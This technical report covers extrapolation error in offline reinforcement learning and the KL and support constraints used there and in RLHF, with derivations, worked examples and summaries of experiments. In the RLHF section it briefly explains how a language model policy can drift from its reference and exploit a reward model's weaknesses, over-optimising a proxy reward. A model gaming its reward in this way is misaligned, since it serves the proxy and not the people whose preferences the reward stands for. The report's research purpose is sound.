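# Extrapolation error in offline reinforcement learning, and KL and support constraints from control tasks to RLHF

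## Offline reinforcement learning, RLHF and how a policy is kept near its data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns only from a fixed record of past decisions and their outcomes, and it cannot try actions itself until training ends. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies reinforcement learning to language models. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to give answers that the second model scores highly.

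In both offline reinforcement learning and RLHF, training favours whatever a learned estimate rates highest, but the estimate is least reliable for actions or answers unlike those in its training data. Both fields address this by keeping the trained system near that data. A system can stay near the data in at least two ways, by matching how often the data contain each action or by merely avoiding actions the data do not contain. Much of the offline literature concerns the difference between these approaches, and it is an open question how far either has the same effect on a language model as on a simulated robot.

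### States, actions and values

The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard formal setting, a Markov decision process. At each step the learner observes a state s, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and takes an action a. The environment returns a reward r(s,a) and a new state s′. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards from some point on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, which is at most 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.

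The Q-function Q(s,a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It obeys a recursive equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[Q(s′,a′)]

Here E is the average over the next state s′ and the action a′ that the policy chooses there. A Bellman backup computes the right-hand side from current estimates and moves Q(s,a) towards the result.

Suppose a robot takes a step, earns a reward of 1 and arrives in a state with two available actions, whose values are currently estimated at 4 and 5. If the policy picks each action half the time and γ = 0.9, the backup gives 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05. Q-learning instead uses the higher estimate, which gives 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. When there are too many actions to search for the maximum, actor-critic algorithms train a separate policy network (the actor) to find actions with high values under the Q-function (the critic).

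Either way, the new estimate includes an old one, which is called bootstrapping. If the data contain no case of the second action in that state, the 5 is a neural network's extrapolation, and the backup uses it to estimate the value of the previous step.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In online reinforcement learning, each version of the policy collects the data for its next update. Off-policy methods also reuse stored data from earlier policies, and each new policy still adds to the store. Offline reinforcement learning, called batch reinforcement learning in older papers, uses a fixed dataset and collects no new data. A behaviour policy π_b, such as a hospital's doctors or an older robot controller, produced the dataset, and π_b is often unknown. The learned policy does not act until training is finished.

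Offline reinforcement learning is attractive in medicine because treatment records already exist, and Levine and colleagues rule out putting a half-trained policy in charge of patients. However, an offline learner cannot correct its estimates by trying actions. An online learner that overrates an action will sooner or later take it, receive a poor reward and revise the estimate.

It can't play safe by copying the dataset either, at least if the aim is to do better than whoever produced it. Improvement requires choosing differently from π_b, and so requires an answer to a question about what would have happened. (Some ignorance is beyond repair. If the dataset contains nothing about the best regions of the environment, an algorithm may have no way to discover them, and Levine and colleagues set that case aside.)

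One family of methods therefore limits how far the learned policy may depart from π_b. A method can accept only policies whose distance D(π, π_b) stays below a cap, or it can subtract a penalty λD(π, π_b) from the objective, where the researcher sets the coefficient λ. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes two places to apply the penalty. Policy regularisation applies it only when updating the policy. A value penalty includes it in the Q-function, which also lowers the value of actions that lead to states where the policy will later depart from the data. Another family, value regularisation, gives poorly covered actions low Q-value estimates or avoids querying the Q-function for them at all.

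### Support, and four measures of distance

The support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives more than zero probability. That is too generous a definition for practical use, since an action with probability one in a billion will hardly ever appear in a dataset. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, use a threshold ε. Their support constraint admits a policy only if

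π(a|s) = 0 wherever π_b(a|s) < ε

Among the actions that remain, the policy may use any proportions it likes. It may take one of them every time.

A density constraint is concerned with the proportions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions:

KL(π‖π_b) = Σ_a π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / π_b(a|s)]

The KL divergence compares the probabilities that the learned policy and the policy that produced the data assign to each action. It averages the log-ratio of these two probabilities over the actions the learned policy takes, so it grows large when the learned policy favours actions that are rare in the data.

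KL(π_b‖π) = Σ_a π_b(a|s) log [π_b(a|s) / π(a|s)]

The reverse direction averages over the data's actions, so it grows large when the policy abandons something the behaviour policy did often.

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence works with the ratio itself, without the logarithm:

χ²(π‖π_b) = Σ_a π_b(a|s) [π(a|s) / π_b(a|s) − 1]²

The χ² divergence squares the ratio π/π_b, so a few actions that the learned policy takes far more often than they appear in the data can dominate the total. Adding 1 to the divergence gives the average of π/π_b over the learned policy's actions. Theoretical papers call quantities of this kind coverage coefficients, and a large value means the data cover the policy badly.

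Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no probabilities at all, only samples and a kernel k, which is a function that scores how similar two actions are:

MMD²(π, π_b) = E[k(a,a′)] − 2E[k(a,b)] + E[k(b,b′)]

Here a and a′ are independent draws from π, and b and b′ are independent draws from π_b. The measure is small when actions from the two policies are about as similar to each other as actions from the same policy. Kumar and colleagues use it as a proxy for the support constraint because π_b is unknown in their tasks.

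These behave differently even in a small example. Suppose π_b takes the first of two actions 98% of the time and the second 2% of the time, while the learned policy π takes each half the time. Then KL(π‖π_b) is 1.27 (with natural logarithms), KL(π_b‖π) is 0.60, and χ² is 11.8, nearly all of it from the second action, which π takes 25 times as often as the data do. With a kernel that scores identical actions 1 and different actions 0, MMD² is 0.46. The support constraint is either satisfied or violated, with no degrees in between. π violates it with ε at 0.05 and satisfies it with ε at 0.01. At 0.01, a policy that always took the second action would also satisfy it.

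### The RLHF pipeline

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, since revised) describes RLHF as one part of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Post-training now also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, used in domains such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. The classic account of the RLHF pipeline is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

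**Supervised fine-tuning.** OpenAI trained its GPT-3 language model to imitate example answers that hired labellers wrote for about 13,000 prompts. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model usually becomes the reference policy π_ref.

**Preference pairs.** For another set of prompts, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs, and each pair has a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l to the prompt x.

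**Reward model.** A network r(x,y) then learns to give each response a score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If one response scores 1 point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt leaves them unchanged.

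The learned reward model is a proxy for human preferences. In a cross-validation test, the InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of labellers from their training group 72.4% of the time, and of labellers from a group they had not seen 69.6% of the time. The training labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so much of the error is probably due to disagreement between people. These figures are for responses like the ones the models were trained on, and don't measure accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

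**Policy optimisation.** Finally the language model itself trains against the reward model. In the vocabulary above, the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode ends after one step. Maximising r(x,y) alone invites trouble, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, explain: the policy may drift away from the fine-tuned model and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The standard objective therefore charges for distance from the reference policy:

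maximise over π: E_x { E_{y∼π}[r(x,y)] − λ KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x)) }

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used the penalty, with a coefficient either kept constant or adjusted during training to hold the KL divergence at a chosen value.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and implementations usually charge the penalty that way too. Write y_t for token number t, T for the last one, and h_t for the prompt plus everything written before y_t. The reward at each token, in the form that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses, is

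r_t = −λ [log π(y_t|h_t) − log π_ref(y_t|h_t)], plus r(x,y) if t = T

The reward model scores the response once, at the end, while the KL penalty applies at every token. If the policy gives a token probability 0.5, the reference gives it 0.1, and λ = 0.05, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.08. If the two probabilities are swapped, it raises the reward by 0.08. The penalty can be negative for individual tokens, but its average over everything the policy might write is never negative. Because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, the token penalties add up to λ times the log-ratio for the whole response. With no discounting, which is how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, penalizing each token and penalizing the whole response give the same objective.

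The usual optimiser in RLHF is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy from the previous one. Many small updates can still take the policy far from where it started, and only the KL term penalises distance from that fixed starting point.

InstructGPT set the penalty weight λ to 0.02. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* settled on 0.05, then found that runs with a 70-billion-parameter reward model did better at 0.0325, while runs with smaller reward models gained nothing from the reduction. This is consistent with the penalty making up for errors in the reward model, though the experiments covered only four values. Coefficients from different papers are also hard to compare, because a reward model whose scores are twice as spread out needs twice the λ for the same effect.

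### Notation

Papers in the two fields use β for different things. Kumar and colleagues use it for the behaviour policy, while in the InstructGPT objective it is the weight on the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues also use it for an annotator's reliability. A reader moving between the two literatures can easily mistake a policy for a number, so the formulas here use the symbols in the left-hand column below instead of β.

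| Symbol | Meaning | What some papers write |
|---|---|---|
| π_b | Behaviour policy, which produced the dataset | β in Kumar and colleagues; π_β in Levine and colleagues |
| π_ref | Reference policy, from which the RLHF penalty measures distance | ρ in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* |
| λ | Penalty coefficient | β in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*; τ in Liu and colleagues; α in Levine and colleagues |
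| ε | Support threshold | The same letter also serves as a cap on divergence in Levine and colleagues |

In this report, γ is the discount factor, as usual. In the InstructGPT paper, γ is instead the weight, set to 27.8, on an extra term that keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text.

The reference policy is also easy to confuse with the behaviour policy. In RLHF, the behaviour policy is whatever wrote the responses that people compared. For InstructGPT, those responses came mostly from the supervised models, with some from later PPO models, so π_ref and π_b were closely related but not identical.

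### Proofs, experiments and training reports

Mathematical proofs depend on their assumptions. For example, Kumar and colleagues bound how far a constrained policy can fall short of the best one, assuming a limit on the error of each Bellman backup. Whether a real neural network satisfies that limit has to be tested empirically.

An advantage of experiments on control tasks, which mostly use simulated robots, is that researchers can run the finished policy in the simulator and compare its actual return with the return its Q-function predicted. They can also change the dataset and hold everything else fixed. These experiments can identify causes, though in environments far smaller than the space of possible texts.

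Language tasks have no simulator that returns the true reward. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the common substitute, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023. A large "gold" reward model replaces the human judges, and a smaller proxy model is trained on its labels. Researchers can then train a policy on the proxy reward while tracking the gold reward. If the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls, the policy has over-optimised. Researchers can measure when this happens and whether a larger λ delays it. But the gold model is also a neural network, and it may make some of the same errors as the proxy where human judges would not.

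Reports from large-scale training describe the systems people use, but developers tend to change many things at once and seldom repeat an expensive run with only the KL penalty changed. A successful run without the penalty shows that training can succeed without it under that reward and recipe, but not what effect the penalty would have had.

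## Derivations of how value estimates for untried actions go wrong

A Bellman backup can use the estimated value of an action missing from the dataset. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) called the resulting mistake extrapolation error and traced it to absent data, model bias and training mismatch.

### The three causes

The simplest cause of error is missing data. If the dataset has nothing at or near the pair (s′,a′), its estimated value depends on how the learner generalises from other pairs, and it can be wrong by any amount. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. Taking a₁ in s₀ leads to s₁ and earns a reward of 1, which is the only reward. Taking a₀ in s₁ leads back to s₀. The dataset contains exactly those two steps, which are the steps the best policy takes.

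They then apply a kernel method, which estimates a value by averaging over similar recorded cases. With only one record of each action, the method gives an action the same value in both states. If γ = 0.9, the values are 5.26 for a₁ and 4.74 for a₀, which are correct for the recorded state-action pairs. But the method also assigns 5.26 to a₁ in s₁, where it was never tried, so the policy takes a₁ there too and earns nothing.

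Model bias can also affect recorded actions. When the environment is partly random, a backup should average over next states using their true probabilities, but an offline learner has only the frequencies in its data. If an action succeeds half the time but the dataset contains two successes in three tries, the backup uses a success probability of two thirds.

Training mismatch arises because a network's accuracy on each action depends on that action's weight in the loss. Training samples the dataset uniformly, so an action that makes up 1% of the data gets 1% of the weight, even if the learned policy takes it every time. Reweighting the loss towards the actions the policy takes most often helps only if the dataset contains those state-action pairs, a point Kim and Lee (2026) repeat in *Frictional Q-Learning*.

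### An exact formula for the error

With finitely many states and actions, a table can hold a separate value for each state-action pair, and Fujimoto and colleagues can calculate the error exactly. They show that Q-learning on a fixed batch of data converges to the correct values for a different environment, where each action leads to each next state as often as it did in the batch. In that environment, a pair that never appears in the batch ends the episode immediately and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table.

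Write p for the true transition probabilities, p_B for the frequencies in the batch, and Q_B for the values of a policy π in the environment built from the batch. The error is the true value minus the estimate, so an overestimate has a negative error:

e(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Q_B(s,a)

Both Q and Q_B obey a Bellman equation. Replacing Q with Q_B + e in the true equation and subtracting the other one gives a recursion:

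e(s,a) = Σ_s′ [p(s′|s,a) − p_B(s′|s,a)] × [r(s,a,s′) + γ Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) Q_B(s′,a′)] + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) e(s′,a′)

The first sum is the error from this step, which arises because the distribution of next states for the action in the batch differs from the true one. The other term is the discounted error from later steps.

Suppose the action with two recorded successes in three tries has a true success probability of 1/2 and gives no immediate reward. Success leads to a state worth 10, and failure leads to one worth 0. With γ = 0.9, the action's true value is 4.5, but the estimate from the batch is 6. The recursion gives the same difference between the true value and the estimate, (1/2 − 2/3) × 0.9 × 10 = −1.5. If an earlier step always leads to this one and the policy always takes this action, the earlier step has an error of 0.9 × −1.5 = −1.35, even if the batch describes that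 earlier step perfectly.

### When a policy can be evaluated without error

A policy's overall error is the average size of e(s,a) over the pairs the policy visits. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this error is zero for all reward functions if and only if p_B equals p at every pair the policy visits. "For all reward functions" is necessary because an estimate can be right by luck. For example, if every reward is zero and the table starts at zero, even untried pairs have correct values.

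In a deterministic environment, taking an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, so one record is enough to make p_B equal p for that state and action. The paper's main theorem about evaluation follows from this. In such an environment, a policy has zero error for all reward functions exactly when it is batch-constrained, meaning that every state-action pair it uses is in the batch.

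If all the pairs are in the batch, the first sum in the recursion is zero at every step, so the total error is zero. Conversely, a missing pair ends the episode in the batch's environment but not in the real one, so the two values differ for some reward function.

A batch-constrained policy might not exist, since a recorded action could lead to a state with no recorded actions. Fujimoto and colleagues rule this out by requiring that every next state in the batch also appears as a starting point, unless the episode ends there. Complete trajectories satisfy this automatically. They also show that Q-learning restricted to recorded pairs then finds the best batch-constrained policy, which is at least as good as the behaviour policy from any state in the batch. (BCQ, their algorithm for neural networks, only approximates this restriction.)

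The argument fails in a random environment because one record no longer shows where an action leads. If an action succeeds half the time, ten records of it will contain exactly five successes only about a quarter of the time. More records bring p_B closer to p, but guaranteeing exact equality may take infinitely many. Staying within the batch therefore removes the problem of absent data but leaves model bias in place. For example, an action tried once with a lucky result is in the batch, but its estimated value is badly inflated. The threshold ε in a support constraint can exclude such rare actions, although the recorded outcomes of a common action may still have misleading frequencies.

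### Why errors become overestimates

Nothing so far makes the errors lean upwards. A network extrapolating to an untried action may guess too low as easily as too high. The bias comes from taking a maximum, as Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning*, show with Jensen's inequality. Let Q* be the values under the best policy and Q̂ an estimate that is correct on average for every action. Then

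E[max_a Q̂(s,a)] ≥ max_a E[Q̂(s,a)] = max_a Q*(s,a)

The highest estimate is always at least as large as the estimate for any particular action, so its average is at least as large as the average estimate for any particular action.

If two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability, the higher estimate is +1 three times out of four and averages 0.5. With ten such actions, the average is almost 1. If the errors all rise and fall together, there is no bias, because choosing among the actions gains nothing. Fakoor and colleagues find a strict overestimate when the errors are only weakly correlated, and one that grows with the errors' variance.

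Value estimates are likely to vary most for actions far from the data. Suppose a recorded action has an accurate value estimate of 0, while an untried action is worth −2 and its estimate is equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low. If the estimate is −7, the policy chooses the recorded action and the error does no harm. If it is 3, the policy chooses the untried action and gets −2 instead of 0. The higher of the two actions' estimates averages 1.5, although the better action is worth only 0.

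Online Q-learning has the same bias. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the offline setting adds a difficulty, because the action with the highest estimate may also lie outside the data. In an actor-critic algorithm, training the actor to choose actions with high estimated values has the same effect as taking an explicit maximum.

The direction of the bias depends on whether the optimiser maximises or minimises its objective. Chemical engineers often minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, so the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes values for untried controls that are systematically too low. The error is still optimistic, because it makes the controls look better than they are.

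### How errors accumulate

Kumar and colleagues follow these errors from one backup to the next. Let ζ_k(s,a) be the size of the total error after k rounds, |Q_k(s,a) − Q*(s,a)|. Let δ_k(s,a) be the new error in round k, which is the gap between the network's value and the result of an exact backup from the previous round. Then

ζ_k(s,a) ≤ δ_k(s,a) + γ E_s′[max_a′ ζ_{k−1}(s′,a′)]

The total error is at most the new error plus the discounted error at the next state, for whichever action there has the worst estimate. This follows from the triangle inequality and the fact that the maxima of two functions can't differ by more than the functions themselves do at their point of greatest difference. (Kumar and colleagues print the maximum outside the average over next states. The two versions agree when each action has one possible next state, but only the one above is safe in a random environment.)

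If every new error were at most d, the total error would stay below d/(1 − γ) once the effect of the starting values had faded. For γ = 0.99, that is 100d. But for untried actions there may be no such d, because training reduces δ only at recorded pairs, while the maximum is taken over all actions.

Errors in the values of untried actions spread to the values of recorded ones. Kumar and colleagues plot the errors in a small gridworld and find that ordinary backups spread large errors from poorly covered state-action pairs to well-covered ones. Fakoor and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which an inflated target raises the value of a recorded pair, the network generalises from that higher value to untried actions, and their values inflate the next target.

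### An example with one state

The whole loop can occur in an environment with a single state and γ = 0.99. The dataset contains only action a, which gives a reward of 0 and returns to the same state. The untried action b would do the same, so the true value of both actions is 0. Suppose that the network calculates both values from one shared weight, so that its estimate for b is always 1.05 times its estimate for a, and that the estimate for a starts at 1.

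The backup for a uses the higher value in the next state, which is 1.05 for b, and gives 0 + 0.99 × 1.05 = 1.0395. Training raises the estimate for a to 1.0395, and the shared weight raises the estimate for b to about 1.09. Each round multiplies the estimate for a by 1.0395, so it doubles about every 18 rounds and reaches about 48 after 100. A backup that used only the recorded action would multiply it by 0.99 each round, leaving about 0.37 after 100.

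The training loss does not reveal this, because in every round the network exactly fits its target for a, so δ is zero at the only recorded pair. All the new error is at b, where it is always 5% of the estimate for a and grows as that estimate grows.

The same network and data that amplify an overestimate also correct an underestimate. With a starting value of −1 instead of 1, action b is estimated at −1.05, which is worse than a, so the maximum picks a and the estimate shrinks in magnitude to −0.37 after 100 rounds.

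The estimate keeps growing whenever γ times the ratio between the two actions exceeds 1. With γ = 0.99, an untried action that looks just over 1% better is enough to cause this. With γ = 0.9, the 5% in the example would not be enough. Below the threshold the estimate settles, but not necessarily near the true value. For example, if γ = 0.99 and both actions gave a reward of 1 each time, their true value would be 100, but a ratio of only 1.005 would put the estimate for a at about 198.

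Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, prove that Q-learning can diverge under the same condition in an environment with four states. The best policy takes one step, earns 1 and stops. The dataset includes that step and a worthless detour through a second state to a third, with no record of what happens after that. The network's estimates for the second and third states are w and βw, where w is a positive shared weight and β is greater than 1/γ. Each update moves w towards γβw, which is larger than w, so w grows without limit. Eventually the detour looks better than the best policy. Gulcehre and colleagues note that the proof shows only that divergence can happen, not how often it will.

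Gulcehre and colleagues' own method backs up only the values of recorded actions and picks the highest-valued action only once, when the policy is used. This stops the loop, but the final choice still depends on extrapolation. In the one-state example, b's estimated value would still be 5% higher than a's. Choosing b is harmless there, but it would be a bad choice if b were actually much worse than a, so they also train the network to rank recorded actions above the others.

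### Shared weights in real networks

A fixed ratio between two actions is an artificial assumption. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, replace it with a quantity that they can measure in a neural network. Let x be a recorded state-action pair and x* the next state together with the action the policy prefers there. Define G(x*,x) as the inner product of the network's gradients at the two points. It measures how much a small update that raises the value at x also raises the value at x*. When

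γ G(x*,x) > G(x,x)

the target rises faster than the estimate that is chasing it. Yue and colleagues call this self-excitation. In the one-state example, G(a,a) is 1 and G(b,a) is 1.05, which gives 1.0395 > 1 again. For a whole dataset, the test is whether the matrix γG(X*,X) − G(X,X) has an eigenvalue with a positive real part.

Real networks can be much worse than the example. In an ordinary two-layer network with two inputs, Yue and colleagues found that raising the value at (0.1, 0.2) raised it about 4.5 times as much at (4, 4). They explain that such networks become linear for large inputs, so the effect of an update grows with distance. This also makes actions at the edge of the permitted range look attractive, and the preferred actions did move there as the estimates diverged.

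Yue and colleagues also used the theory to predict when a run would fail. From steps 450 to 500 of one run, they calculated that the estimates would become infinite at step 605, and the network collapsed at that point. Larger discount factors made divergence more likely, as the inequality implies. However, the analysis assumes that the policy's preferred actions stabilize during training, which the researchers observed but could not explain. It also omits the slowly updated copy of the network that most practical algorithms use to calculate targets.

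One remedy changes the network and leaves the policy unconstrained. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, makes each update affect distant inputs less. This prevents runaway growth in the value estimates, but a stable estimate for an untried action can still be wrong.

### Why fresh data helps

In the one-state example, an online learner would soon try b because b has the higher estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimates can be useful online, since they lead the policy to explore where the value estimates are most uncertain. If b had its own entry in a table, both values would fall by 1% per round with experience.

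With the shared weight, a few tries of b are not enough to stop the estimate growing. If the learner fits equal numbers of records for a and b by least squares, the two actions have identical targets, but the network can only produce values 5% apart. The fit is a compromise, and the estimate still grows by about 1.4% per round. It starts to shrink only when b makes up more than 78% of the data. An online learner reaches that share because it keeps choosing b, and needs about 3.6 tries for every old record of a. A fixed dataset split evenly between the two actions stays at 50%, so the estimate diverges through training mismatch even though every action is in the data.

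More data of the same kind does not help either. A million records of action a would leave the multiplier at 1.0395, and Kumar and colleagues found in experiments on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, that larger datasets did not solve the problem. The dataset needs records of the actions the learned policy selects, which are determined only during training.

Some datasets contain enough different actions for Q-learning to work without a special correction for untried ones. Levine and colleagues cite QT-Opt, a Q-learning system that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged robot attempts without such a correction. The logs came from a series of earlier experiments and probably covered a wide range of grasps. Further training with new attempts still improved the policy considerably.

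Extrapolation can also be useful when it stays close to the data. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites DMG, a 2024 method whose backups blend the values of recorded actions with the values of actions slightly beyond them. DMG reduces overestimation while letting the network generalise a little, which a strict batch constraint would prevent.

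## Controlled experiments that isolate extrapolation error

A policy trained offline can perform badly for reasons other than extrapolation error. The dataset may be too small or contain no good behaviour, the network may have overfitted, or the algorithm may be too weak for the task. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups ran experiments that held some of these factors fixed and varied others.

### Two agents, one dataset

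Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents at once on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Both used DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm. The active agent moved the robot, with random noise added to its actions, and stored every step in a buffer. The passive agent learned from the same buffer but contributed nothing to it. Over a million steps, the passive agent did much worse than the active one in every trial.

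The active agent learned to hop from this buffer, so the buffer contained enough data and exploration, and the algorithm and network were adequate. The agents differed only in their random starting weights and in whose actions filled the buffer, so only the active agent could try the actions it overestimated and correct its estimates.

Fujimoto and colleagues also checked the value estimates against Monte Carlo returns. To compute these returns, they ran the simulator from each of 100 recorded state-action pairs to the end of the episode under the current policy and added up the discounted rewards. The passive agent's estimates diverged, while the active agent's were stable.

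Two more versions of the test used fixed datasets of a million steps each. The first was the full training history of an agent that explored with much more noise, so it contained a wide variety of states and actions. DDPG's value estimates were still highly unstable, and it performed worse than the agent that had collected the data. The second dataset came from a trained expert. DDPG soon switched to actions the expert did not take, its value estimates rapidly diverged, and it failed to learn. A network trained to copy the expert did well with the same data, so a lack of good examples can't explain DDPG's failure.

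Changing the dataset changes many things at once, but Fujimoto and colleagues also ran a test that varied only how far the policy could move from the data. BCQ chooses among actions that a generative model proposes as typical of the dataset, and it can adjust each one by at most Φ. On expert data, a larger Φ led to lower returns and less stable value estimates. This is fairly direct evidence that moving away from the data causes these problems, though the test covered only the expert task.

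### Larger datasets and random datasets

Kumar and colleagues tested whether overfitting, which more data usually fixes, explains failure on a fixed dataset. They trained SAC, another actor-critic algorithm, on varying amounts of expert data from HalfCheetah. The policy earned negative returns, while its Q-values were positive and so large that the researchers plotted their logarithms. Adding data did not close the gap between the Q-values and the actual returns.

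This is evidence against ordinary overfitting or a simple shortage of data as the cause. It doesn't rule out that more data could help, because a larger expert dataset mostly adds more records of the same good actions.

Kumar and colleagues also trained TD3, a refinement of DDPG, with no constraint keeping it near the data. They used two datasets of a million steps each, one from a near-optimal policy and one from a policy that chose its actions uniformly at random. TD3 often did well on the random data but did poorly on the near-optimal data, the opposite of what we would expect if the quality of the recorded behaviour mattered most. They attribute this to the uniformly random policy giving every action the same probability, which leaves no action out of distribution.

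Fujimoto and colleagues found something similar in two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm. DDPG learned both from only 5,000 random steps. However, they note that random actions generally don't reach enough different states in harder tasks. Comparing random and expert data therefore doesn't isolate the effect of action coverage, since the two kinds of data also contain different states. Doing well on random data is also a modest achievement when the baseline is a policy that acts at random.

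### Tandem learning in Atari games

An agent that learns passively could fail because of bootstrapping, the data or the way its network generalises. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated these factors. They repeated the two-agent experiment on 57 Atari games with Double DQN, a form of Q-learning for small sets of actions, and called the design tandem learning. (It resembles a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals saw the same scenes but only one controlled their movement.)

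The passive agent generally failed here too. The two agents assigned similar values to the actions the active agent preferred, but their values for the other actions differed more. After 100 million steps, they preferred different actions in more than 75% of recorded states, on average.

To test bootstrapping, Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent the active agent's targets, so both networks learned from identical data and targets. The passive agent no longer overestimated values compared with the active one, but it still learned effectively only in the easiest games. Bootstrapping had made the errors larger but had not caused them.

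In another version, the researchers froze a trained agent, let it keep playing, and trained an exact copy on the resulting data. The copy's performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games. Bad starting weights can't explain the collapse, because the copy started as a good player. Neither can a small dataset or memorisation, because the frozen agent kept generating new data.

The copy's play also collapsed when the copy learned to predict the frozen agent's returns instead of using Q-learning. This training involves no bootstrapping and no maximum over actions. The copy's predictions became accurate on the frozen agent's data even as its play deteriorated.

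A network can have a low average error on the data and still choose bad actions. Suppose a game has four actions and the frozen agent acts at random 1% of the time. In any state, each action the agent does not prefer makes up 0.25% of the data. If the copy's network overrates one of these actions by 2 points and is otherwise correct, its mean squared error is only 0.01. But if that action is really 1 point worse than the best one, the copy will choose it every time. Because the copy picks the action with the highest estimate when it plays, taking a maximum can still introduce bias during play, even though the training targets are free of it.

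The other tests mostly point to missing actions:

- When the active agent took more random actions, the passive agent came closer to matching it. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the previous action, made no substantial difference.
- Giving the passive agent a larger buffer mostly delayed its decline, and giving it more updates on the same data made it worse. The second result rules out insufficient training.
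- When 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank considerably. At 50% it disappeared.

The network also matters. The passive agent performed as well as the active agent when it used the active agent's first four layers and trained only the last. When it instead learned to reproduce the active network's estimates for every action in each recorded state, the gap shrank greatly and closed in some games but not in others, so missing information about actions may not fully explain the gap. Small mistakes also lead the passive agent into states that the active agent rarely visits.

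Ostrovski and colleagues compare the effect to overfitting, because a network trained for long enough on any fixed distribution exploits the gaps in it. The frozen-agent experiment rules out memorisation of a limited sample, but not this broader kind of overfitting. An earlier study by Agarwal and colleagues trained agents offline on Atari with good results. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that dataset size explains the difference, since those agents learned from complete training histories of 200 million steps, while the standard tandem experiment uses a buffer of 1 million.

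### One improvement step instead of many

The learners in the tandem experiments can choose any action. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when a learner stays near the data but improves its policy repeatedly. The paper's one-step algorithm estimates the Q-function of the behaviour policy, so its backups use only actions like those in the data. It then improves the policy only once, with a penalty on KL(π‖π_b).

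They compared it with two alternatives that used the same penalty. The multi-step algorithm re-estimates the Q-function for the improved policy, improves the policy again, and repeats this several times. The iterative algorithm alternates small updates to the Q-function and the policy, as most actor-critic methods do. The datasets come from D4RL, a standard collection for offline reinforcement learning, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy. They tried six penalty settings for each algorithm and averaged each result over ten runs.

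| Dataset | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Walker2d, medium and expert | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
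| Walker2d, random | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Hopper, random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

On medium data, the one-step algorithm performed best in all three comparisons. All the algorithms learned from the same data, so neither a shortage of data nor poor exploration can explain the difference. The iterative algorithm's performance often improved at first and then collapsed unless the penalty was strong. With a very strong penalty, all three algorithms performed about equally, because the penalty kept their policies close to π_b.

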